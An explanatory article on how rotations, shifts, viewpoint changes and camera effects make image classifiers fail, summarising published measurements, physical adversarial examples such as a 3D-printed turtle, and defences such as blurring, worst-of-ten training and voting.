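# How rotations, viewpoints and camera effects make image classifiers fail

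## What a misleading transformation is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "turtle" or "baseball". Most are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled photographs. A network can score well on test photographs and still fail when someone tilts the picture, photographs the object from another side or lengthens the exposure. A person would still name the object easily, and nothing has been painted on it or added to the image file.

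A transformation is a change to the image, the scene or the camera that can be described by a few numbers, such as an angle or an exposure time. It is called adversarial if it was found by a search, people still recognise the object, and the classifier gives the wrong label. The term comes from work on "adversarial examples", which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Transformations can also occur without an attacker, for example when a badly mounted camera tilts the picture.

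### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels reaches the network as 268,203 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set during training, and produces one score per label. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The label with the highest probability is the answer.

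A classifier with only three labels might give a photograph of a turtle the scores 4 for "turtle", 2 for "rifle" and 1 for "mug". These scores convert to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier chooses the right label. Real label lists are longer. The standard test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes its most widely used version as having 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training pictures.

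The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier did on one picture. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. In the turtle example, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If changing the picture swapped the scores of "turtle" and "rifle", the true label's probability would fall to 11% and the loss would rise to about 2.17. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while a search for failures keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

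### Pixel noise, and why a rotation is something else

The best-studied way to raise the loss is pixel noise: small changes to individual pixel values, computed to mislead a particular model. The simplest recipe, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call the "fast" method, takes one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y the true label and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss, and the method moves every value by ε in that direction. With ε at 16 on a scale of 255, people see at most a little grain.

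Researchers have used that limit, the largest change to any single pixel value, as a proxy for whether two pictures look the same to a person. Pictures with nearly equal pixel values do look alike, but pictures can also look alike when their pixel values differ greatly.

If a black picture 200 pixels high has a white vertical line, one pixel wide, down the middle, rotating the picture by 3 degrees about its centre moves the line sideways by about five pixels at the top and bottom edges. The line leaves its old column completely in roughly 160 of the 200 rows. A person sees the line lean slightly, but in each of those rows a pixel value has dropped from 255 to 0, which is sixteen times the change that an ε of 16 permits.

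The whole change, meanwhile, takes one number to describe. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write a rotation by θ with a shift by (δu, δv) as a rule for where each pixel goes, measured from the centre of the picture:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Most pixels land between grid points, so the software blends neighbouring values to fill the new grid, and that changes still more numbers.

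Real photographs behave like the white line. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every test picture in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and every result exceeded the usual limits on pixel change. They also trained a classifier to withstand pixel noise. It labelled 54.13% of the pictures correctly under noise, but only 15.50% under the worst rotation and shift they could find (up to 30 degrees and three pixels). An ordinary classifier scored 0% under noise and 25.94% under rotation and shift, so on these pictures training against noise lowered accuracy under rotation and shift. That harm may not generalise, since both kinds of classifier scored below 1% on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the training did not help there either.

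### What changes, and who chooses the change

The simplest transformations alter the flat image after the camera has taken it. Anyone with the file can rotate, shift or rescale it on a computer, even thousands of times, and still know the true label.

A change of pose or viewpoint happens in the scene. Pose is the object's position and orientation, and viewpoint is the camera's position and direction. Changing either can reveal surfaces that were not visible in the original photograph, so editing that photograph cannot reproduce the change. Even rolling an object onto its side differs from rotating its image, because rotating a photograph of a chair tilts the floor too, whereas laying the chair on its side leaves the floor level. Experiments on pose therefore need a 3D model or new photographs.

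Camera effects arise as the camera turns a scene into an image file. Exposure, shutter, lens and in-camera processing all affect the pixel values, and some of the detail they discard can't be recovered by later correction, such as the detail in an overexposed patch whose pixels have all reached 255, the maximum value in an 8-bit image.

Each of these changes can happen by chance, as with a tilted phone or a low sun, or be introduced by a tester or an attacker. A tester deliberately tries a range of transformations to find weak spots before customers do. An attacker wants one particular failure and needs a way to cause it. The distinction matters when reading results, because a failure that takes a long search to find may hardly ever happen by chance. But Engstrom and colleagues found failures without much searching. They report that small random rotations and shifts alone could cut accuracy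 by up to 30%, and conclude that the classifiers might be unreliable even without an attacker.

Testers and attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. Computing the gradient in the noise recipe requires the model's internal weights. Someone with query access can only submit pictures and read the outputs, but that is enough for many transformations. A rotation with a shift has just three parameters, so it is practical to run a grid search, which tries every combination of evenly spaced values. For example, 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts make 775 pictures. A grid search over 268,203 separate pixel values would be infeasible. Worst-of-k, a method that takes less computation than grid search, draws k transformations at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

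### Clean, random and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a tester has ten photographs and allows five rotations: −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees. The classifier's record looks like this.

| Photographs | Correct with no rotation | Correct rotations, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 5 |
| 3 | yes | 4 |
| 2 | yes | 3 |
| 1 | no | 0 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged pictures that the classifier labels correctly, here nine out of ten, or 90%. Random accuracy is the average share it labels correctly under a randomly chosen transformation. The classifier is right on 38 of the fifty combinations of picture and angle (20, 12, 6 and 0 from the four rows), so its random accuracy is 76%. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture only if the classifier is right under every transformation tried. Four of the ten pictures pass, or 40%. Worst-of-k accuracy falls between the two because it counts a picture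 only if the classifier is right under all k randomly drawn transformations. With two different angles drawn for each picture, the expected figure is 64%.

All three numbers describe the same classifier and the same ten photographs, and any of them could be reported as the headline result. Clean accuracy predicts performance in the field only if the pictures taken there resemble those in the test set, including in how level and centred they are. Random accuracy is a closer guide if the random transformations resemble those that occur in practice. Making a 20-degree rotation as likely as no rotation is convenient for testing but poorly reflects how people hold phones.

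Worst-case accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to misread. The 40% means that six of the ten pictures, including the one that failed with no rotation, have at least one angle at which the classifier is wrong. It does not mean that the classifier would be wrong 60% of the time, because it does not measure how often those angles occur. The figure also depends on the range of angles allowed and how thoroughly the tester searched it. Testing another angle, such as 15 degrees, can lower the figure but not raise it, so a published value is an upper bound on the true one. Worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure when an attacker can set the angle. None of the three measures quite fits a car that photographs a sign from thirty angles as it drives past, because the outcome depends on how the car's software combines the thirty answers.

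### Noise that has to survive the camera

Researchers usually compute pixel noise for one exact file and feed that file straight to the network, but a phone or a car gets its images through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the noise would still mislead a classifier after being printed and photographed. They had full access to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. They printed clean and noisy pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used codes in the corners to straighten and crop the photographs automatically. With the fast method and an ε of 16, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed noisy pictures right, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. It had got 36.3% of the noisy files right before printing, so printing and photographing them barely reduced the noise's effect.

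Subtler noise was much less effective after the images were printed and photographed. One method takes many tiny steps towards the label the classifier rates least likely. At the same limit, the classifier correctly labelled 1.0% of this method's files before printing, but 60.0% of the photographs. With ε at 4, it was right about as often on noisy photographs as on clean ones (75.8% against 76.8%). Kurakin's team attributed this to the noise depending on fine adjustments among exact pixel values, which photographing destroys. Each experiment used about a hundred pictures, and the conditions favoured the noise because the camera pointed roughly straight at the page and software removed any remaining tilt.

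In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that this kind of noise stops fooling a car's camera when the distance or angle changes. They mainly tested a detector, a model that labels every object in a scene and draws a box round each. They printed stop signs with and without noise and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The detector found signs carrying iterative noise 45% as often as clean prints at the shorter distance and 96% as often at the longer one. They argued that an approaching car would misread the sign over a small range of distances at most, and that a majority vote over successive video frames would correct the error.

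The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the clean prints, so the 96% is a ratio of two low rates. One kind of noise, computed against a separate sign classifier, did more harm, not less, from further away (70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres, 23% at 1.5), probably because its pattern was coarser. The authors acknowledge that they tested the effect of angle only in a simple way. Their experiments showed that noise computed for one view tends to fail in others, but they did not try to compute noise for many views at once.

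The reply came within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, conceded the observation: enlarging a noisy picture of a cat by a factor of just 1.002 was enough to bring back the correct label. He then computed new noise over many random scales, and after that over rotations and shifts as well, and the wrong label held. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, worked this into a general method, which chooses the altered picture x′ that maximises an average over random views t:

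average over t of [ log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong label in each view. The second penalises visible differences from the original x, and λ balances the two. At every step the program draws a new batch of views and adjusts x′ to improve the average result across them. This adjustment requires the gradient, and therefore full access to the model. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and t includes rendering that pattern in a random pose and light.

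The group 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it "rifle" and took 100 photographs while walking round it. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as "espresso" received that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. These results contradict the general claim that a change of view defeats noise, at least when the attacker has the classifier's weights. Making the pattern work over a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible change to the surface. The simulation covered every orientation of the object but varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units.

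In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, pointed to obvious artefacts in the cat picture that withstood both scaling and rotation, and argued that fooling a detector is different from fooling a classifier. A classifier in these tests receives a neatly cropped object, whereas a detector has to place its own box, usually a little off, and the pattern must work wherever the box falls. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence that any physical object could fool a detector. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had made such objects themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they computed patterns over frames from a dozen videos of stop signs and stuck the prints on a real sign. Two of the three patterns fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, which was much more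 extreme, did better.

By the end of the year the two sides nearly agreed. Noise can keep working across changes of distance and angle if someone computes it to withstand them, but on a real sign it then has to be large enough for people to see. These findings concern networks from 2015 to 2017 and don't show how a 2026 model would classify the same turtle.

As a control, Athalye's group also showed Inception v3 the versions without adversarial noise. It classified the plain printed turtle and baseball correctly every time. In simulation, however, it correctly labeled ten ordinary 3D models in random poses only 68.8% of the time on average, with large variation. Its accuracy was 70.0% on a thousand ImageNet photographs after random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees with some rescaling, shifting, grain and change of brightness, compared with its usual 78.0% on ImageNet. The 68.8% and 70.0% figures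 are random accuracies as defined above. Some of the shortfall may come from the rendering, the plain backgrounds and the added grain, but nobody had designed any of these pictures to mislead.

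## Rotating and shifting a flat photograph

Random tilting, with a little rescaling and grain, lowered Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet by eight percentage points. In a 2017 paper revised in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much further accuracy falls when someone chooses the tilt to cause errors. They tested three classifiers that were close to the state of the art at the time: a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; a classifier for the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10; and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, for ImageNet.

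### The range and the three searches

The group allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's size in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels for the small pictures and 24 pixels (8%) for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Within these limits a person still recognises the picture easily.

To see what the rotation-and-shift formula does, take a pixel 100 columns to the right of the centre and 50 rows below it. Rotate the picture by 30 degrees, then shift it 24 pixels right and 12 up:

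u′ = 100 × 0.866 − 50 × 0.5 + 24 = 85.6
v′ = 100 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.866 − 12 = 81.3

The pixel ends up about 34 pixels from where it began. The bottom right corner starts 149 columns to the right of the centre and 149 rows below it, and the rotation alone would put it more than 200 rows below the centre, well outside the frame. The picture loses its corners, and the software fills the gaps with black.

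Engstrom's group compared grid search with worst-of-10 and with gradient ascent, which works well for pixel noise. The grid was the one of 775 versions described earlier, with angles two degrees apart and, for ImageNet, shifts in steps of 12 pixels. Gradient ascent is possible here because blending neighbouring pixels makes the loss change smoothly with the angle and the two shifts. The program starts from a random angle and two random shifts, then takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

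| Accuracy of the standard classifiers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random versions | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search, 775 versions | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Under grid search, the ImageNet classifier still classified fewer than a third of its test pictures correctly, and the CIFAR-10 classifier almost none. ImageNet scoring is strict and counts mistaking one terrier breed for another as an error, so some of these failures are confusions between similar classes. This matters less for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes range from frogs to trucks.

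Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On ImageNet, accuracy was 60.42% under a grid of shifts alone and 44.98% under a grid of rotations alone. On the digits, accuracy was 89.80% under shifts alone and 70.98% under rotations alone, but only 26.02% under both together, a much bigger loss than the sum of the separate losses. Testing each transformation separately would have made the digit classifier look fairly safe.

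### Why gradient ascent fails

Two hundred steps of gradient ascent did hardly more harm than a single random draw on ImageNet, and slightly less on CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent is reliable with pixel noise because climbs from different starting points tend to end at similarly high loss. Engstrom's group plotted the loss against angle and sideways shift for a few pictures and found many separate peaks, a lot of them low. A climb stops at a low peak because every small step leads down, even if the classifier is still right and a much higher peak lies ten degrees away. The digit plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

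They suggest that having so few parameters makes this worse. A search over an angle and two shifts has far fewer directions in which to keep improving than a search over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The angles that fool a classifier also needn't be adjacent. For the same picture, it can be wrong at 8 degrees, right at 14 and wrong again at 22.

A tester who had tried only gradient ascent on the ImageNet classifier would have overstated the classifier's robustness, reporting a worst-case accuracy of 63%, about twice what the grid search found. Even the grid figure is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

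### Why ten guesses often suffice

Suppose that a share p of the allowed transformations misleads the classifier on a particular picture. A random draw misses them all with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

probability that at least one of k draws misleads = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance of drawing at least one misleading version is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With p = 0.02 it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and reaching 90% would take 114 draws. A grid search tries all 775 versions, so if 2% of them mislead the classifier, it finds all of those, about 16 pictures.

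Engstrom and colleagues counted the misleading grid points for each picture. Most pictures had only a few, but for a sizeable minority at least a fifth of the grid misled the classifier. The table also shows that the errors are concentrated on certain pictures. If every ImageNet picture were equally fragile, a random accuracy of 63% would mean p = 0.37 for each, and only about 1% of pictures would be classified correctly in all ten draws. The actual figure was 48%, because the classifier labels many pictures correctly at nearly every angle.

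Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift per image caused about 81% of the accuracy loss that grid search caused on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST. The low MNIST figure is consistent with a classifier that fails on many digits, but only at rare combinations of angle and shift. For ordinary photographs, someone who submits ten such copies and reads the labels has a good chance of finding an error, without knowing anything about the model or using one result to choose the next copy.

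### Lost corners and pixel noise

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, but this cropping can't be the main cause of the failures. The group placed each picture on a black canvas large enough that nothing left the frame, and trained new classifiers on pictures prepared in the same way. The ImageNet classifier scored 73.60% on these when unrotated, 46.59% under a random transformation and 15.38% under grid search, failing more often than with cropping. The CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 91.81% to 6.55%. The black filling isn't essential to the failures either. With the gaps filled by a mirror image of the picture's edge, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still scored only 5.37% under grid search.

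Training a classifier to withstand pixel noise gave little or no protection. On the digits, it cut grid accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 6.02% but lowered clean accuracy by twelve points. Rowe and colleagues later saw a loss on CIFAR-10 instead of the small gain Engstrom's group found, so whether this training helps probably depends on the details of the training and the search. When Engstrom's group combined noise with rotation, the damage roughly added up, which suggests that the two exploit different weaknesses. Training on rotated pictures helps more, though much less on ImageNet than on digits.

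### The smallest transformation that changes a label

Engstrom's group credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with first noticing that small rotations and shifts mislead neural networks. *Manitest* looks for the smallest transformation that changes each picture's label, rather than counting errors over a fixed range. This requires a way to compare, say, 5 degrees of rotation with 2 pixels of shift. The paper's measure follows the picture along a gradual path from its original to its transformed state and adds up the small changes on the way. Subtracting one picture from the other doesn't work, because once a thin figure has moved clear of its old position, moving it further no longer increases the difference. The search spreads outwards from the original picture until the label changes.

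A three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could be made to change its label by transformations that people could hardly see, for pictures of average robustness or below. The network was weak by later standards, with an error rate of 22.7% on unchanged pictures. A two-layer version had a similar error rate, 25.0%, but was much less robust.

This search becomes very slow as the number of parameters grows. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced it with a search that follows the gradient, keeping only the part of each step that a geometric transformation can produce. This made it practical to test ImageNet networks. In one example, a barely visible transformation changed the predicted label from "sorrel", a type of horse, to "basset". Engstrom's group objected that a gradient-based search may stop far from the best answer, for the reasons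 above. But every transformation that Kanbak's method returns does change the label, so the score may understate a network's fragility but not overstate it.

### How one pixel can change the label

Unlike a shift of 24 pixels, a shift of one pixel is invisible. Most of the classifiers described so far are convolutional networks, and in principle shifts should not affect their answers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so if the picture moves one pixel to the right, the results move with it. Averaging over all positions at the end would then give the same answer wherever the object was.

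In practice, networks save computation by shrinking the intermediate results, often by keeping only every second value. Take a row of four pixels with alternating dark and light stripes:

0, 1, 0, 1 → keep the first and third → 0, 0

Now shift the row by one pixel, letting the value that falls off the end re-enter at the start:

1, 0, 1, 0 → keep the first and third → 1, 1

The stripes are the same in both rows, but the next layer receives solid dark in one case and solid light in the other. Averaging at the end can't repair this, because one row averages 0 and the other 1. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Under the sampling theorem, avoiding it requires at least two samples for every repeat of the finest pattern. These stripes repeat every two pixels, and the shrinking leaves only one sample per repeat.

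Shifts by an even number of pixels do no harm in this example, but each further halving doubles the multiple required. After five halvings, the network is guaranteed to treat two pictures alike only if one is the other shifted by a multiple of 32 pixels. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the total reduction factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network of the time. Exact agreement is then guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60).

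Azulay and Weiss tested whether labels actually change, using six ready-made networks with a thousand ImageNet pictures each. In the mildest test, they cut a random square from the photograph, scaled it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background 224 pixels wide, and moved it by one pixel. The third test replaced the black with colours blended from the photograph's edges, and the fourth enlarged the small photograph by one pixel without moving it.

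The label changed up to about 30% of the time. One version of ResNet-50 changed its label 14% of the time in the square-cutting test and 29% on the black background. A second version, from a different software package, did so 6% and 20% of the time. The tests altered each picture once, in a way fixed in advance, with no search for a bad shift, so these figures correspond to random accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. They include every change of label, and a few of those will have corrected an error.

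Azulay and Weiss raised the objection that a small photograph on a black background looks like nothing in the training set, and tested it by varying the photograph's size. A one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time when the photograph nearly filled the frame, and about 30% of the time when its size was 100 pixels. They then sorted ordinary cropped photographs by how closely they resembled training pictures. The labels almost never changed for the closest matches, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs.

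They trace this to how photographers usually frame their subjects. Nearly every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet appears as a centred close-up of the face. The network trains on randomly cropped copies of these close-ups, so it learns to ignore small shifts in similar pictures, but nothing in training forces it to do the same for a terrier across a field. Random cropping therefore solves the problem for typical pictures, but can't be relied on for images from a car or robot, where no photographer centres the subject.

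Aliasing probably contributes to the failures under rotation too. Over a small region, a rotation is nearly a shift. Turning a picture by 2 degrees moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by 3.5 pixels and one that is 50 pixels from it by about 1.7, so each region lands differently on the network's sampling grid. That would help explain why the loss rises and falls so abruptly as the angle changes, although Engstrom's group didn't test this.

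### Blurring before shrinking

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding values. If each value in the striped row becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 turns into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (treating the ends as joined). The shifted row turns into the same values, so it no longer matters which half the network keeps, but the blur also removes the stripes.

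Designers of networks had largely given up blurring because max-pooling, another way of shrinking that keeps the largest value in each small window, gave better accuracy. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to combine blurring with max-pooling. He split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding half the results, and put the blur between them. In his example, ordinary max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row first moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, so the largest gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.25.

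Zhang then gave ImageNet networks two randomly shifted copies of each picture and counted how often the labels agreed. The blur raised agreement from 89.20% to 91.31% for ResNet-50 and from 78.18% to 82.51% for AlexNet, an older network. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose slightly (from 76.16% to 77.04% for ResNet-50), which surprised him because blurring discards information. In short clips of a picture turning slightly, the blur also reduced how often ResNet-50 changed its label between successive frames, from 6.79% to 5.67%.

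These are modest gains for a remedy that works perfectly on the stripes. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks themselves and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for small photographs on a black background. They explain the shortfall with the example of a single bright pixel. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the pixel's position. Both rows add up to 8, so the shift has done no harm yet. But networks also contain steps that suppress low values. If the next step lets through only values above 5, the first row yields nothing and the second yields 6. Whether such a step undoes the effect of the blur depends on the weights the network has learned.

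Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network that never discards values. Shifts had no effect on its predictions on CIFAR-10, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at roughly 80%. This approach takes too much computation for large photographs. Zhang estimates that the later layers of a typical network would need up to 256 times as much.

An alternative that needs less computation still discards values but chooses which ones based on the content. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) compares the possible halves and keeps the one with the larger values, so the striped row gives 1, 1 before and after the shift. This works exactly for whole-pixel shifts but less well for fractions of a pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares this method with a redesigned vision transformer. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and relate them to one another.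 Cutting into patches also shrinks the picture, and transformers suffer from shifts too. The accuracy of a small transformer called XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% on unchanged ImageNet pictures to 50.9% under the worst whole-pixel shift. With content-based selection, it scored 68.4% in both cases, but 62.9% when half-pixel shifts were allowed. The redesigned network scored 70.5% on unchanged pictures, 69.9% under whole-pixel shifts and 69.5% under half-pixel shifts.

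### Newer models and real camera movement

Those results depend on the shifts being cyclic, meaning that whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other, as in the striped row. But a camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by scaling ImageNet pictures to 256 pixels and moving a 224-pixel window across them. They used a thousand pictures in which the object stays fully inside the window at every position.

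Two of the tested models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, come from the era of very large training sets. OpenCLIP learned from two billion image-caption pairs. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, and a simple classifier on top turned its output into ImageNet labels. ConvNeXt-L is a more recent convolutional network, and AFC is one designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts. The table shows the share of pictures whose predicted label changed under at least one permitted shift.

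| Model | Label changed, shifts of 1 pixel | Label changed, shifts of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| AFC | 2.7% | 12.3% |

OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50, which learned from about 1.3 million pictures, so more training data alone evidently isn't enough. The comparison is slightly uneven, because OpenCLIP had no trained classifier on top and took its labels from the most similar known pictures. DINOv2 halved the rate, and so did ConvNeXt-L with ordinary training on ImageNet.

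The paper's headline figure is much higher, with a one-pixel shift producing a significant change for about 40% of pictures in the best models, but it measures changes in a picture's representation. This is the list of numbers a model computes from the picture before assigning a label, and other programs often use it directly. Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 pictures of the same category had the most similar representation, then checked whether the shift changed the closest match. It did in 38% of cases for DINOv2 and 43% for OpenCLIP. This test is demanding because the two best matches among 1,300 golf balls may be almost tied, so a tiny difference can swap them. The figure matters for image search but is weak evidence of how often a classifier gets the object wrong.

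Their own remedy leaves the network alone and changes what it sees. A fixed rule scores every possible smaller window in the picture, and the network receives only the window with the highest score. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the same window usually still wins, and the network gets exactly the same input as before. The rule doesn't even have to find the object. For a picture n pixels wide, a window of k pixels and shifts of up to Δ, the chance that no shift changes the chosen window is at least

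((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that every window is equally likely to win. The numerator counts the windows that all the shifted pictures share, and the denominator all the windows that occur in any of them. With n = 256, k = 150 and Δ = 1 this is (105/109)², or 93%. In practice the result was better, because a network often gives the same label to two different windows. With this step in front, DINOv2's label changed for only 1.2% of pictures under one-pixel shifts, and its accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the shifts grow, and it covers whole pixels only.

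Recent tests of rotation measure things closely related to classification, but they don't repeat the 775-version grid. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines vision encoders, the parts of vision-language models that turn a picture into a representation. Their representations of a picture and its rotated copy stayed very similar up to 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that. This is encouraging for the range that Engstrom's group searched, but it doesn't rule out errors within that range, because an average hides the fragile pictures that a worst-case search finds. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, handles rotated pictures significantly better if a program first turns each one to its most typical orientation, so rotation must still have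 been reducing its accuracy without that step.

Larger turns remain a problem for DINOv2 in at least one task. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests segmentation, in which the model labels every region of a picture. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top scored 0.762 on upright pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift, 0.456 after a quarter turn, and 0.476 with the picture upside down.

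## Training, voting and proofs against rotation

The simplest remedy for a classifier that fails on rotated images is to train it on them. Engstrom and colleagues tried this and two stronger defences, and tested all three with the same grid search as before.

| ImageNet classifier | Unchanged pictures | One random rotation and shift | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
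| Random rotations and shifts in training | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Training on the worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |
| Ordinary training, with voting | 73.19% | – | 40.21% |
| Random training, with voting | 72.44% | – | 44.46% |
| Worst-of-ten training, with voting | 74.92% | – | 56.45% |

### Random rotations in training

Random training rotates and shifts each training picture by a new random amount every time the program uses it. On handwritten digits this nearly solved the problem, raising grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79%. On CIFAR-10 it raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by only a point and a half and lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

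Training on random transformations lowers the average loss, whereas a grid search looks for the highest loss. Suppose a picture has a loss of 3 at 5% of the allowed transformations and 0.1 at the rest. Its average loss is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.25. Fixing the bad 5% completely would lower that average by only about 0.15, and training draws a bad version of the picture only about once in twenty uses. A classifier can therefore have a low average loss even if almost every picture has an angle that fools it.

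That can't be the whole explanation, since the same training worked on digits. Ten simple shapes are probably easier to learn at every angle than a thousand kinds of object. The fall in clean accuracy is also puzzling, because worst-of-ten training also uses only transformed pictures and its clean accuracy didn't fall. A shortage of level pictures may have contributed. With angles spread evenly from −30 to 30 degrees, only about one training picture in fifteen is within 2 degrees of level, and the classifier did better on randomly tilted pictures than on level ones.

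A classifier trained on rotated pictures learns partly to handle the way the gaps left by rotation are filled, not just the rotation itself. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on rotated pictures with black corners scored 59.87% under a grid search with black corners, but 40.55% when a mirror image of the picture's edge filled the gaps. Alternating the two fillings during training gave 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored edges.

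### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom's group then used worst-of-10 for training. Each time the program uses a picture, it tries ten random versions and adjusts the weights only for the worst one. In the example above, the chance that at least one of the ten draws is bad is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The expected loss is therefore about 1.26, and correcting the classifier on the bad 5% of versions would now lower it by 1.16.

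This raised grid accuracy on ImageNet to 52.76% and left clean accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training. The method takes about six times as long as ordinary training, which runs the network forwards once per picture to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient, because it runs the network forwards ten times and backwards once. Training on the worst of all 775 grid versions would presumably work better, but would take hundreds of times as long.

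### Voting

Voting does not change the trained network. The program makes several copies of each picture, rotates each copy by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of the picture's size, then returns the label the network gives most often. This helps because the angles that mislead a classifier are often isolated, so the correct labels at neighbouring angles outvote the wrong one.

The vote tends to return the label the classifier gives most often near the picture's current angle, so it lowers accuracy where the classifier is usually wrong. If the classifier is right on 70% of such copies and always gives the same wrong label on the others, a vote among eleven copies is right 92% of the time. If it is right on only 40%, the vote is right 25% of the time. On digits with ordinary training, voting lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. An attacker may already have turned the digit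 by 30 degrees, so some of the copies are at 45 degrees, far from anything in the training set.

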